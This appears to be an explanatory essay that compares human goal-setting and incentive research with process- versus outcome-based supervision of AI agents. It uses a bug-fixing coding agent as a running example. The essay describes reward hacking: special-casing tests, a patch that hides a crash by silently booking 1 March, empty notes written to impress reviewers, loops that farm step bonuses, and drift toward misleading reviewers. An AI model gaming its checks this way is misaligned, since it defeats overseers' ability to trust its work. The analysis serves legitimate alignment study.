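# What human goal-setting research implies for process-based versus outcome-based supervision of AI

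## What process and outcome mean in psychology and in AI training

A supervisor can judge how someone works or what the work achieves. A swimming coach, for example, may ask for a longer stroke or for a win. Psychologists and economists have spent decades comparing the two approaches in people. AI developers now face a similar choice when they train their systems. They can score the final result, which is called outcome supervision, or the separate steps that lead to it, which is called process supervision. It is hard to tell whether the research on people offers any guidance on that choice, partly because the terms are ambiguous. "Performance goal" has at least three meanings in psychology, and "process supervision" has two in AI.

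### Goals in sport and at work

In sport psychology, a process goal concerns how an athlete carries out a skill, such as keeping the elbow still during a darts throw. A performance goal is to meet a personal standard, such as a swimmer's goal of beating a personal best of 62 seconds. An outcome goal concerns the end result, usually winning or ranking above others. A swimmer who beats 62 seconds but finishes fourth has met the performance goal but missed the outcome goal of winning.

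Different fields use these labels differently. *The performance and psychological effects of goal setting in sport* (Williamson et al., 2022), a review of 27 studies, notes that research outside sport uses "performance goal" for a focus on a specific task outcome, such as selling twenty contracts in a month. In achievement goal theory, which began with research on motivation in schools, the same phrase often means wanting to outdo other people, which in sport would be an outcome goal. Researchers can also label the same experiment differently. When novice dart throwers aimed for the highest possible score, the original studies called this a "product" or "outcome" goal, but Williamson and colleagues treat it as a performance goal.

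Organizational psychologists add the learning goal, which is to find strategies or master a skill rather than reach a set score. A salesperson new to a region might aim to discover five ways of reaching buyers before worrying about how many contracts to sign. Unlike a process goal, where the coach has already chosen the method, a learning goal requires the person to find one. A reviewer who marks an AI system's steps against a known good method resembles the coach.

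### Goal-setting theory

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed the best-known theory of goals, mostly from studies of work and laboratory tasks. Their core finding is that people perform better with specific, difficult goals than with easy goals, vague ones such as "do your best", or no goal. This holds when people already know how to do the task, accept the goal and get feedback on their progress. Williamson and colleagues quote Locke and Latham's range of effect sizes, 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. At 0.5, the average person with a specific, difficult goal does better than about 69 per cent of people without one.

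Locke and Latham propose four ways that goals affect performance. A goal directs attention towards activities that serve it and away from those that do not. It makes people work harder and persist for longer. It also leads them to use strategies they already have or look for new ones. A vague goal has weaker effects in all four ways because people can decide for themselves what is good enough.

The last mechanism explains why the theory has a limit. Someone who has no workable strategy gains little from trying harder, and a demanding target may keep them from experimenting enough to find one. Locke and Latham therefore came to recommend learning goals for people in the early stages of a complex task, based on laboratory experiments.

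Most of the evidence behind the core finding comes from studies that set targets for results, such as a number of units produced or correct answers given. This evidence shows that clear, demanding targets work for people with the relevant skill, but not that a target for results works better than an equally clear target for method.

### Goals, incentives and accountability

A goal is what a person aims at. An incentive is what the person gets paid for. Accountability is the expectation of having to justify oneself to somebody else. Writers on supervision often conflate the three, but in a single job a person can aim at one thing, be paid for another and have to justify a third.

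A primary school teacher's own goal may be for the children to enjoy reading. The school district may pay her a bonus when test scores rise (an output incentive) or pay her for each day she turns up to teach (an input incentive). Her head teacher may expect her to explain how she chose her lessons (process accountability) or may ask only how the class did (outcome accountability). Her goal, the incentives and the forms of accountability can all apply at once, and they can conflict. An experiment that changes her pay is weak evidence about what would happen if the head teacher started asking her to explain her choices.

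Measures also have different kinds of faults. Noise is variation in a measure that does not come from the person's own actions, such as when a flu outbreak in test week lowers scores. Distortion is the degree to which a measure rewards actions out of line with their true value, such as when a multiple-choice test makes hours of multiple-choice drill look like good teaching. Gaming is raising the score without doing what the measure's designers wanted it to track, such as when a teacher changes students' wrong answers on a test. Researchers call similar behavior by an AI system reward hacking.

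### A coding agent and its training

Suppose a booking website crashes whenever a customer picks 29 February. A developer gives the bug report and a copy of the code to a coding agent, an AI system that reads files, runs commands and edits programs. The agent has to find the fault, change the relevant files and submit a patch (a set of line edits). *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes these parts of bug fixing.

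The agent can be graded in two ways. One is to run tests on the finished patch. In *SWE-Master* (2026), some tests reproduce the bug, so they fail before the repair and should pass after it. Others already pass and check that the repair hasn't broken the rest of the program. The agent earns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. An automatic check of a final result like this is called a verifier. The other way is to have a reviewer, who may be a person or another AI model, grade each step of the agent's work.

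Developers turn these grades into training through reinforcement learning, a method in which a system improves by trial and scoring. The method has four basic ingredients:

- The **policy** is the agent's rule for choosing what to do. It gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. In a language model, the network itself plays this part.
- A **trajectory** is the full record of one attempt. In *SWE-World* (2026), each step of the record holds a written thought, an action such as opening a file, and the response of the computer.
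- The **reward** is the numerical score.
- The **update** is a small change to the network's internal weights that makes actions with better-than-usual scores more likely next time.

The agent attempts many bugs, often several times each, and an update follows each batch of attempts.

What counts as a good action depends on how the training adds up rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give the standard rule: at each step, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected total of present and future rewards, or

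*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the reward for the current step, *r*₂ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and values below 1 give later rewards less weight. If only the final tests carry a reward, every term but the last is zero, so a decision at step 3 gets its credit from a test result at step 40.

This makes it possible for an agent to learn from outcomes, but it also creates the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which of many steps caused a good or bad result. An agent may take 39 sensible steps and make one mistake in a date calculation. When the tests fail, all 40 steps receive the same reward of zero. The faulty step stands out only over many attempts, some with the mistake and some without.

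The instruction to fix the bug, which the agent reads before it starts, is closest to a goal in the psychologist's sense; the test score and the reviewer's mark are not quite goals. A reward arrives afterwards and changes the policy, whether or not the agent knew how the scoring worked. It somewhat resembles an incentive, though the agent receives nothing it could spend. A reviewer who reads the steps seems more like someone holding a person to account.

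### Scoring the ending and scoring the steps

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) gives the usual definitions. Outcome supervision provides feedback on a final result, and process supervision provides feedback on each step of a chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. OpenAI also saw a safety benefit in process supervision because it directly trains the model to reason in ways that people endorse, whereas a correct final answer may come from reasoning that nobody would approve.

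Few developers can afford a human reviewer for every step of every attempt, so they usually train a second model, called a process reward model, to score intermediate steps. The model receives the task, the work so far and the next step, and outputs a score for that step. Its training labels can come from people, an automatic procedure or both, as *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes.

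*VeriGate* (2026) describes the trade-off. A trustworthy verifier is hard to fool, but it gives a single score for a long piece of work without indicating which steps helped. A process reward model gives much denser feedback, but its judgements are learned from data, so it can be biased or badly calibrated, and an agent can learn to exploit its mistakes.

### Two meanings of process supervision

Under the definition above, process supervision means that every step gets a score (step-level scoring). Some AI safety researchers use the term more strictly, to mean that real-world results never affect the score (result-blind scoring). Process supervision often has both features when a human marks the work line by line, but not when a machine produces the labels.

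A method from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, shows how. They wanted step scores for mathematics problems without paying people to write them, so they defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure that potential, they had a language model, the "completer", continue the solution from the step in question eight times, and they compared each final answer with the answer key. The soft version of the score is a simple fraction:

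score of a step = continuations that reach the right answer ÷ all continuations

The hard version is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does.

On the booking site, the agent might, at step 7, wrap the faulty code in a handler that hides the crash and quietly books the customer in for 1 March. The completer then finishes the job eight times from there. Six of the patches pass every test, because no test checks which day was booked. Step 7 therefore scores 0.75, although a competent reviewer would have marked it down at once.

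The agent therefore has a score for every step, and each score is a forecast of the test result. Although this scoring is step-level, it is not blind to the result, so anything the tests don't measure is also missing from the step scores.

Later work found other cases where such scores don't match whether a step is sound. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) points out that a flawed step can get a good label because the completer repairs the mistake and still reaches the right answer. According to *SCAN* (2025), the label reflects only the chance that this particular completer will succeed from that point. A sound but unusual repair could therefore score zero because the completer was too weak to finish it.

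Some automatic step scores take a different form. In *SWE-MILE* (2026), a bug-fixing agent earns credit during the task for inspecting the relevant files and for the share of failing tests it has made pass so far. Only the credit for inspecting files concerns method, because the share of tests passed is an outcome measure applied before the task is finished.

The options for the coding agent fall into four cells:

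| | Score uses observed results | Score uses judgement alone |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole job | Tests run on the finished patch | A reviewer reads the finished patch without running it |
| A score for every step | Share of continuations from that step that pass the tests | A reviewer judges each step before seeing what comes of it |

Result-blind process supervision belongs in the bottom right cell, but it also requires that each step be trained only on its own score. If training adds up the scores over the whole attempt, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, an early step still gets credit for high scores on later steps. The agent could then gain by writing a misleading comment at step 3 that makes a poor edit at step 9 look sound. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, states the stricter rule in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* that a training signal should never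 pass back through a sequence in which the system acts on the world and the consequences play out.

The rule limits only the scoring, so the agent can still look at results. It can run the tests at step 8, read the output and change its approach at step 9, and the reviewer of step 9 can consider that output. But the test result, good or bad, may not affect the score for the edit at step 7.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to score an agent's step, from a cautious method to ordinary reinforcement learning. In the most cautious, overseers judge whether the step would help if they had to finish the job themselves. In a looser version, they predict how useful the step will be if the agent continues, but don't watch what it does next. A third method is to simulate the rest of the job and score the step by the simulated result. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer waits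 for the real result and scores the step by that. Farquhar and colleagues expect safety to decline roughly in this order and the agent's measured reward to rise.

### Ought's case for supervising process

Much of the current vocabulary goes back to a 2022 essay from Ought, a non-profit then building an AI research assistant. The essay places machine learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. Developers build a process-based system by breaking a task into parts that people understand and supervising the reasoning steps directly. They build an outcome-based system by optimising the whole system at once and supervising only its final results.

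One of the essay's examples is an AI adviser for business decisions. An outcome-based adviser would train on business returns and learn to make whatever choices looked good in hindsight. A process-based adviser would learn to imitate choices that a human supervisor judged good in advance, after a thorough evaluation with AI tools. An adviser between the two might imitate human choices but use an opaque predictor of long-term returns to choose among options that people rate about equally. Ought expected most real systems to fall somewhere between the two, and conceded that neural networks always involve some outcome-based optimisation, because training sets their internal weights to whatever makes the whole network perform well.

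Ought gave two reasons for preferring process. The first is that many important tasks have no outcome to train on, or the outcome arrives too late. Scoring a forecast about the long-term effects of a vaccine, for example, could take thirty years. People do trust some work without having seen it succeed before. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. If developers could divide long tasks into short pieces that people can judge on their merits, AI might help with forecasting and policy as well as with jobs that give quick feedback.

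The other reason is safety, because outcome measures capture what seems good, which is not always what is good. Ought argued that a capable enough system trained on an outcome score will eventually compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is an easier way to get a high score than doing the work. If a system is never trained on the outcome measure, training doesn't reward it for gaming that measure.

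The safety argument depends on result-blind scoring, because step scores that come from continuations and tests inherit the tests' faults, as the 1 March booking shows. Result-blind scoring still allows some gaming, since the agent gains from impressing the reviewer. Byrnes expects explanations written for reviewers to drift over time towards subtle manipulation, and towards plain disinformation wherever the reviewers cannot check, though he thinks this is much less dangerous than a system that learns to seek power in the world.

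The argument from missing outcomes has a different weakness, because it depends on people being able to divide the task well. Ought itself called this the fundamental problem. Past results were discouraging, since systems trained end to end had beaten systems with a hand-built structure in computer vision and language processing. A commenter on Ought's essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, added that anyone running a process-based system would face strong pressure to optimise it for the final metric anyway.

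Missing outcomes are hardly an issue for the bug on the booking site, because the tests run in minutes. They would matter far more if the developer had asked for a redesign whose value depends on how easily other programmers can maintain the code in five years. The safety argument applies even to the small bug, but its weight there depends on how much a patch can get wrong and still pass the tests.

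## What theory predicts about rewarding steps or results

A patch can pass its tests and still be wrong, and economists have long studied the general problem of what happens when people work for a score that captures only part of what their employer wants. They treat it as a principal-agent problem. The principal is whoever wants the work done, such as an employer, a homeowner or an AI developer, and the agent is whoever does it. The principal cannot see everything the agent does and often knows less about the job, so the principal has to reward something observable.

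### One task and a noisy measure

In the simplest version, the agent has a single task. A shop owner pays a salesperson a commission, but sales depend partly on the weather. A higher commission gives the salesperson more reason to work, but it also makes more of their income a matter of luck. Most people dislike that and want higher average pay in return. Under some standard simplifying assumptions, the commission rate that best balances the two is

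α = 1 ÷ (1 + ρcσ²)

Here α is the share of each extra pound of value that goes to the salesperson, ρ is how much they dislike risk, c is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome to them, and σ² is the variance of the luck. With no luck, α is 1 and the salesperson keeps all of each extra pound, though the owner can recover that money by paying a lower base salary. If ρcσ² is 3, α falls to a quarter.

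So incentives should be weaker where results are noisier. But the formula doesn't explain why so many employees get a fixed wage even when their employer can measure their output well. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this by noting that most jobs involve more than one task.

### Several tasks and one measure

Pay for one task can draw attention away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a dispute over paying teachers for their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would give up on curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills in the exam. In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills (task 1), which the test measures, and higher-order thinking (task 2), which nothing measures. The best rate of pay for test results is

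α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ [1 + ρσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the school of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more tiring one task becomes as the teacher does more of the other.

The denominator accounts for noise, much as before, but the numerator is new. Suppose the test has no noise, so that the denominator is 1, and B₁ is also 1. If the two tasks don't compete, C₁₂ is zero and the best rate is 1. If C₁₂ is half of C₂₂ and the tasks are equally valuable, the best rate is 0.5. If C₁₂ is still half of C₂₂ but the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as the measured one, the best rate is zero, even though the test measures basic skills perfectly. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the best rate is above 1.

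A second example shows how even a small bonus can do serious damage. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure care. Suppose the builder will do a normal day's work for a flat fee and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and care. The homeowner can then ask for a sensible mix and will get it. If the homeowner adds any bonus for speed, the builder can earn more by moving hours from care to speed, without working any harder, and so stops taking care altogether. In this model, a job done without care is worth nothing, however early it finishes. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the homeowner should offer no bonus.

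That conclusion holds only if the agent does some useful work without a bonus. If a developer gave every attempt the same reward, a coding agent would learn nothing from the rewards, but it would keep the habits it had from earlier training.

Principals have tools besides pay. They can monitor quality alongside a piece rate, or split a job so that one worker gets the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another gets the rest. They can also forbid activities that compete with the work they want, as a developer does by making test files read-only so that an agent can't edit them.

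*Multitasking, Dynamic Complementarities, and Incentives* (Fryer and Holden, 2013) tested the central prediction in fifty Houston schools. In half of the schools, chosen at random, fifth-grade students earned $2 for each mathematics objective they mastered in a practice program, their parents earned the same, and their teachers could earn bonuses. Relative to the other schools, mathematics scores on the state test rose by 0.081 standard deviations, and scores in reading, which was not rewarded, fell by 0.077.

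These averages combine groups with different results. Students who started with high scores gained 0.228 standard deviations in mathematics and did not lose ground in reading. Students who started with low scores also mastered more objectives, but they did not improve on the mathematics test and fell 0.165 standard deviations behind in reading. Two years after the payments stopped, they were still 0.219 behind. The harm from rewarding one task therefore seems to depend on who is doing it, which the basic model leaves out.

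### Noise and distortion

A maths-only test is a poor measure of a teacher's work even if it has no noise at all. The economist George Baker separated the two faults in papers published in 1992 and 2002. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, puts Baker's idea in a convenient form, as the share of the best possible surplus (value minus the cost of effort) that a measure allows the two parties to reach:

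share of best surplus = φ × ψ

φ = (d·y)² ÷ [(d·d)(y·y)]

ψ = 1 ÷ [1 + ρσ²/(y·y)]

The list d gives the true value of a unit of each activity, and the list y gives how much that unit adds to the measured score. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. If you draw the two lists as arrows, φ is the squared cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a low φ means high distortion, and noise affects only ψ.

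For a teacher whose mathematics and reading lessons matter equally, d is (1, 1). A test of mathematics alone has y = (1, 0), so φ is 1 ÷ (2 × 1), or 0.5. Even with no noise, paying the teacher based on that test achieves only half of the best possible surplus.

Noise and distortion in a score have different consequences in AI training. A coding agent doesn't need higher pay to accept rewards that depend partly on luck, so noise mainly increases the computation the developer needs. Averaging the scores of 100 independent attempts cuts the random error to a tenth. Averaging doesn't reduce distortion, and further training pushes the agent harder towards whatever raises the score.

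### The coding agent's ten units of effort

Suppose the agent repairing the booking site has 10 units of effort to divide among a real fix (r), special-casing the tests (s) and empty investigation notes (n). Special-casing means writing code that recognises the test dates and returns the expected answers. Only the real fix has value, at 3 per unit. The tests give a score of 3r + 4s, because special-casing makes tests pass faster than understanding the fault does. A credulous step reviewer gives a score of 2r + 3n, because thorough-looking notes impress the reviewer more than a short edit does. The agent puts all its effort into whichever option adds the most to its score per unit.

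| Measure | Real fix, per unit | Special-casing, per unit | Empty notes, per unit | Where the effort goes | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 3 | 4 | 0 | Special-casing | 0 |
| Credulous reviewer alone | 2 | 0 | 3 | Notes | 0 |
| Tests plus credulous reviewer | 5 | 4 | 3 | Real fix | 30 |
| Reviewer who spots empty notes, alone | 2 | 0 | 0 | Real fix | 30 |
| Tests plus a reviewer fooled by notes and special-casing | 5 | 6 | 3 | Special-casing | 0 |

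Rewarding the sum of the two scores, 5r + 4s + 3n, leads to a full repair, although rewarding either score alone leads to a worthless patch. The sum works because real work raises both scores, while special-casing raises only the test score and notes raise only the reviewer's score. The result also depends on how the scores are weighted. If the reviewer's score counts w times as much as the test score, a unit of real work adds 3 + 2w to the total, compared with 4 for special-casing and 3w for notes, so real work adds the most only when w is between 0.5 and 3.

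If the reviewer learns to spot empty notes, the reviewer's score alone is enough. The reviewer doesn't have to catch every one, because empty notes aren't worth writing once they earn less than 2 per unit.

The last row shows how combining measures can fail. Suppose the agent wraps its special-casing in tidy code with a plausible comment, and the reviewer gives it 2 per unit, the same as a real fix. Special-casing then earns 4 + 2w, which is more than the 3 + 2w for a real fix whatever the weight. Adding a second judge doesn't help if it misses the same problems as the first.

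Baker's formula ranks the measures similarly, but with less extreme values. Ignoring noise, φ is 0.36 for the tests, 0.31 for the credulous reviewer and 0.50 for their sum, and it falls back to 0.36 when special-casing gets past both. φ never reaches zero here because the formula assumes that each activity gets harder the more the agent does it, so the agent always spreads its effort across activities. For the same reason, adding the tests to the reviewer who spots empty notes lowers φ from 1 to 0.61, though it would do no harm in the table.

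Budde warns that the index depends on that assumption. In one of Budde's examples, a measure counts two activities equally although only the first has value, so φ is 0.5. But if work on either activity makes the other easier, the best plan already includes some of both, and the true share of the surplus is 0.75. Comparisons should look at where the effort ends up, which depends on both the scoring rule and which shortcuts are easy for the agent.

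Car dealers seem to combine measures in roughly this way. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004), a study of dealership managers' contracts, rated measures on risk, distortion and how easily a manager could manipulate them. Firms appeared to base the main bonus on the best measure available and use other measures to balance the incentives it created.

### When the supervisor knows what works

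In the table, the reviewer who recognises real work needs no tests. The organisation theorists William Ouchi (1979) and Kathleen Eisenhardt (1985) worked out when supervisors are likely to be in that position. Ouchi asked whether managers understand how actions lead to results, and whether they can measure the results. If they understand the process and can watch it, as in a tin can factory, they can supervise behaviour. If they don't understand it but can measure results, as with a fashion boutique's sales, they should supervise results. Managers who can do both can choose between them, but where neither is possible, as in a research laboratory, Ouchi thought organisations have to rely on selecting and socialising people who share their aims.

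Eisenhardt combined this with principal-agent theory, in which watching behaviour costs money and paying for results makes workers' pay depend partly on luck. In a study of shops, she found that sales staff were more likely to receive a salary than a commission when their jobs could be specified more fully in advance.

In *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, the economist Canice Prendergast (2002) argues that employers may be more likely to pay for results when results are harder to predict. Prendergast imagines a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so it tells the manager there what to do, checks that it happens and pays a salary. Profit is harder to predict in Armenia, but the company also knows little about doing business there, so it leaves the decisions to the local manager and pays according to the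 project's profit.

A small model shows the logic. Two possible tasks look equally good to the company, and their returns vary independently with standard deviation σ. The manager can see which is better. Picking the better one earns σ/√π more on average, or about 0.56σ, than picking blindly. Paying for output is worthwhile if

σ/√π > m_y − m_e + B/2

where m_y is the cost of measuring output, m_e is the cost of monitoring effort, and B is the small private pleasure the manager gets from a favourite task. Leaving B aside, if output costs $50,000 more to measure than effort, σ must be above about $89,000. With three tasks to choose from, the threshold drops to about $59,000, because the best of three tends to be better than the best of two. Complicated jobs therefore favour payment for results too, provided that an overall measure of the result exists.

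The evidence Prendergast collected fits this better than it fits the single-task formula. All three studies of sharecropping found that farmers kept a larger share of the crop where returns were riskier. Three of five studies of franchising found more franchising in riskier settings, and two found no relationship. Among studies of executives, three found weaker incentives under more risk, three found stronger ones and five found neither.

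Prendergast's argument may not hold if Armenian accounts are also easier to doctor. Uncertainty then makes delegation more valuable but also makes the measure worse, and the company may do better to pay for inputs. The same tension exists in AI training. Reviewers know date handling well, so they can judge the steps of the 29 February repair. But an agent looking for a faster algorithm may take steps that no reviewer can rank in advance. In that case a speed test is the better guide, as long as the agent can't tamper with the timer.

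When both steps and results are hard to judge, recent theory gives an answer similar to Ouchi's. In *Misaligned Agents* (2026), the best contract puts more weight on whatever the firm measures well, so managers put too many resources there. Paying more for the poorly measured part would only increase gaming. The firm can offset the problem by choosing a manager who personally favours the part it measures badly. In *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) study a related choice, in which a company pursues a social mission through a biased manager instead of paying for measured impact.

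### When step rewards change what an AI system learns

In the economic models, the agent already knows what each action will earn. An AI system in training has to find this out, so step rewards can affect both how quickly it learns and what it ends up doing.

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give a condition under which step rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged. At every point in a task, any action that is best under the step rewards must also be best under the outcome reward. The two rewards can rank the remaining actions differently. The condition fails if the step rewards tie a bad action with a good one for best, because the agent could settle on either.

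"Best" here means the highest total reward from that point on, assuming the agent continues as well as it can. Suppose the coding agent can either reproduce the crash first or start editing. Reproducing it earns no step reward now but leads to 3 points on the next step. Editing earns 1 point now and 1 on the next step. An agent trained only on the current step's score will edit. If the next step counts with discount factor γ, reproducing the crash is worth 3γ and editing is worth 1 + γ, so reproducing is better when γ is above 0.5. If reproducing the crash also leads to better test results, the same step scores violate the condition when γ is below 0.5 and meet it when γ is above 0.5.

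Step rewards can be somewhat wrong without doing harm. If the best action leads to passing tests 90 per cent of the time and every alternative does so at most 50 per cent of the time, the best action still ranks first as long as the step-based estimate of each action's value is off by less than 20 percentage points, half the gap between 90 and 50.

Wu and colleagues checked the idea on a small task where they could calculate the perfect strategy. The agent bought clues from tools of differing cost and reliability, then guessed a hidden answer. Agents trained on the final result behaved most like the perfect planner, while those trained only on immediate progress behaved most like a rule that looks one step ahead. As the researchers raised γ, the weight given to later progress, the agents switched from resembling the one-step rule to resembling the planner at a value between 0.5 and 0.7. The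 contrast between the two kinds of training also appeared in a small language model given the task in words. The step scores came from hand-written rules, though, so the experiment doesn't show how well a learned process reward model would meet the condition.

Meeting the condition is desirable only if the outcome measure is sound. In the ten-unit example, special-casing scores higher on the tests than the real fix, and step rewards that preserved this ranking would also favor special-casing. The reviewer who spots empty notes violates the condition and gets a better patch. Result-blind scoring gives up any guarantee of matching the outcome score in order to keep the agent from learning to exploit that score.

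### Step rewards that cancel out

Developers who trust their outcome measure can add step rewards that always meet the condition. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the method, potential-based shaping, in 1999. The developer gives each situation a number Φ, its potential, which estimates how promising it is. The extra reward for a move is

γΦ(new situation) − Φ(old situation)

and Φ is zero once the task is over. The agent earns points for moving to a more promising situation and loses them for moving back.

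Suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 2 once the agent has found the faulty file and 5 once it has reproduced the crash. The table compares shaping (γ = 1) with a simple scheme that gives a bonus for every step forward and never takes a bonus back.

| Move | Simple bonus | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Find the file | +2 | +2 |
| Reproduce the crash | +3 | +3 |
| Undo the work | 0 | −3 |
| Reproduce the crash again | +3 | +3 |
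| Submit the patch | 0 | −5 |
| Total | 8 | 0 |

Under the simple scheme, an agent that undid and repeated its work a hundred times would collect 305 points before submitting anything. Some AI systems have exploited this weakness. Shaping removes the incentive because each loop earns 3 − 3 = 0 points.

The total is also zero for an agent that goes straight from start to finish (2 + 3 − 5), so only the test result determines which attempt was better. In general, each potential along the way is added once and subtracted once, and only the starting potential remains. Shaping therefore changes the value of every action available at a given point by the same amount, so it can't change which action is best. This also holds when γ is below 1, as long as training uses the same γ to discount later rewards.

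So shaping can give an agent earlier feedback that it is on the right track, but it can't correct a bad test. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie (2025) proved that if the training data cover the relevant situations well enough, learning from outcomes is no harder statistically than learning from step rewards, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. They suggest that any practical advantage of step feedback probably comes from the limits of current algorithms. But the factor can still be large for a long task. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 40-step repair could need 1,600 times as much data.

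### Predictions to test

These theories lead to several predictions that experiments on people or AI systems could contradict:

- Rewarding one task will harm unrewarded tasks that compete with it for time, and will leave alone or improve those that go with it.
- Rewarding method will work best where the supervisor knows which actions succeed and can see them. Rewarding results will gain ground as the supervisor's knowledge runs out, but only if the agent knows more. A beginner often doesn't, so instructions about method should help beginners most.
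- Gaming will follow the weak points of the measure. People and AI systems will exploit tests that are easy to pass dishonestly, and they will put on a show of diligence for reviewers who can't tell it from real work.
- Combining a step score with a result score will beat either alone when each is open to different tricks, and will help much less when the same trick works on both.
- Noisy results will slow an AI system's learning, and more attempts will make up for it. More attempts will not make up for distortion.
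- Step rewards that keep the outcome measure's best actions on top will speed up training without changing the behaviour it leads to. Other step rewards will lead to different behaviour, which may be better or worse than what the outcome measure would have produced.
- Incentives can have effects after they end. Fryer and Holden extend the multitask model to people who learn about their own ability from how well they do when paid, and whose later learning builds on earlier learning. Some of them should then put in less effort afterwards than if nobody had paid them.

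## Laboratory experiments on learning goals and accountability

Beginners who know less than their supervisors should benefit more from instructions about method than from a demand for results. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea in two sets of experiments. One set asked people either to reach a score or to find strategies, and the other held them accountable for either process or outcome. The results depend on how complex the task is, but the two sets seem to support opposite conclusions.

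### A target score for people still learning

In *Ability/Motivation Interactions in Complex Skill* (1988), Kanfer and Ackerman reported three experiments with 1,010 US Air Force trainees, and they published the experiments in a journal the following year. The trainees played air traffic controllers on a computer. They brought planes in from a queue, moved them down through three levels of a holding pattern and landed them on four runways. They earned 50 points for each landing, and lost 10 for each broken rule and 100 for each plane that ran out of fuel. The hardest of the six rules determined which planes could use the short runways in which weather, and the weather changed about twice a minute.

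In the first experiment, everyone had one ten-minute practice trial. Then 149 trainees received a target of 1,900 points for each of the next three trials, a score that only about one person in ten had reached in pilot tests. The other 167 were told to do their best. The target made no overall difference to landings or errors, although the more able trainees who had received it seemed to pull ahead by the tenth and last trial.

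In the second experiment, 142 other trainees received a target of 2,200 points, but only from the fifth trial, when they knew the task better. They improved more than the do-your-best group from the first experiment.

The third experiment, with 552 trainees, varied what people knew before they started. Half practised the rules for about 40 minutes, and the other half practised the keystrokes for the same time. Some trainees in each group then received the 2,200-point target for the first three of six full trials. The target helped those who had practised the rules and hurt those who had practised only the keystrokes. Both effects were larger among trainees with lower scores on the armed services' aptitude tests.

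This work is limited evidence that a set score harms people who don't yet know how to do a task, though later researchers often cite it as proof. In the first experiment, giving novices a hard target after ten minutes of practice did no measurable harm. In the third, the harm was modest. Trainees with a target landed fewer planes on the first full trial than those without, by about 0.2 standard deviations, judging from the reported test statistics. The good result for late targets also relies on a comparison with an earlier group of recruits. And in the first experiment, the researchers gave everyone in a training group of 25 to 29 people the same goal, so they were in effect comparing about a dozen groups.

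Kanfer and Ackerman attribute the pattern to limited attention. A learner divides attention between the task, unrelated thoughts and self-regulation, which means checking progress, judging it and reacting to the judgement. A target adds to the checking and judging, but it can also make people try harder.

Suppose a learner has 100 units of attention. At first, following the rules takes 95 and monitoring the target takes 15, so the learner is 10 units short and lands fewer planes. After some practice, the rules take only 60, so the learner can monitor the target and put any extra effort it inspires into landing planes.

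Some of the other results fit this account. In the third experiment, trainees with a target scored 5.0 out of 14 on a written test of the rules afterwards, against 5.5 for those without one. Trainees who had practised only keystrokes and then received a target reported paying less attention to the task and having more unrelated thoughts and more negative thoughts about their own performance. They had been as sure of reaching the target as the trainees who practised the rules, so lower confidence doesn't explain why it hurt them. But they reported their thoughts after the last trials, when they had already been doing badly, so the poor performance could have caused the negative thoughts.

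In a follow-up on the same task, *Ability and Metacognitive Determinants of Skill Acquisition*, Kanfer and Ackerman (1990) trained learners to manage their own reactions. Training in controlling emotions helped the less able learners, and training in staying motivated helped the more able ones. This is roughly what one would expect if worry competes with the task for attention and people with attention to spare gain more from extra motivation.

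### Goals to find strategies

None of the air traffic trainees had a learning goal, so the experiments couldn't show whether the trouble came from having a demanding goal or from aiming it at the score. *The Effect of Learning versus Outcome Goals* (Winters and Latham, 1996) compared learning goals with outcome goals among 114 business students, who worked on either a simple or a complex scheduling task. On the simple task, students with an outcome goal produced more correct schedules than students told to do their best. On the complex task, students with an outcome goal did worse than the do-your-best group, and students with a goal to discover a certain number of strategies did better than both.

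In *The effect of distal learning, outcome, and proximal goals* (2001), Gerard Seijts and Gary Latham found the same order among 96 people doing a class-scheduling task.

In the most detailed of these experiments, Seijts, Latham and colleagues (2004, *Goal Setting and Goal Orientation*) asked 170 final-year business students to play a business game in which they ran a mobile phone company for 13 simulated years, starting with 7 per cent of the market. Each year the students could change ten things, including prices, advertising, research and borrowing, and could buy information about the industry and its customers. After the eighth year the government deregulated the market, and the strategies that had worked until then mostly stopped working.

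The researchers assigned each student at random to one of three goals:

| Goal | Students | Average market share at the end | Students who reached 21% | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and use at least six strategies | 50 | 11.1% | 8 | 102 minutes |
| Do your best | 59 | 7.5% | 6 | 95 minutes |
| Reach a 21% market share | 61 | 6.4% | 1 | 91 minutes |

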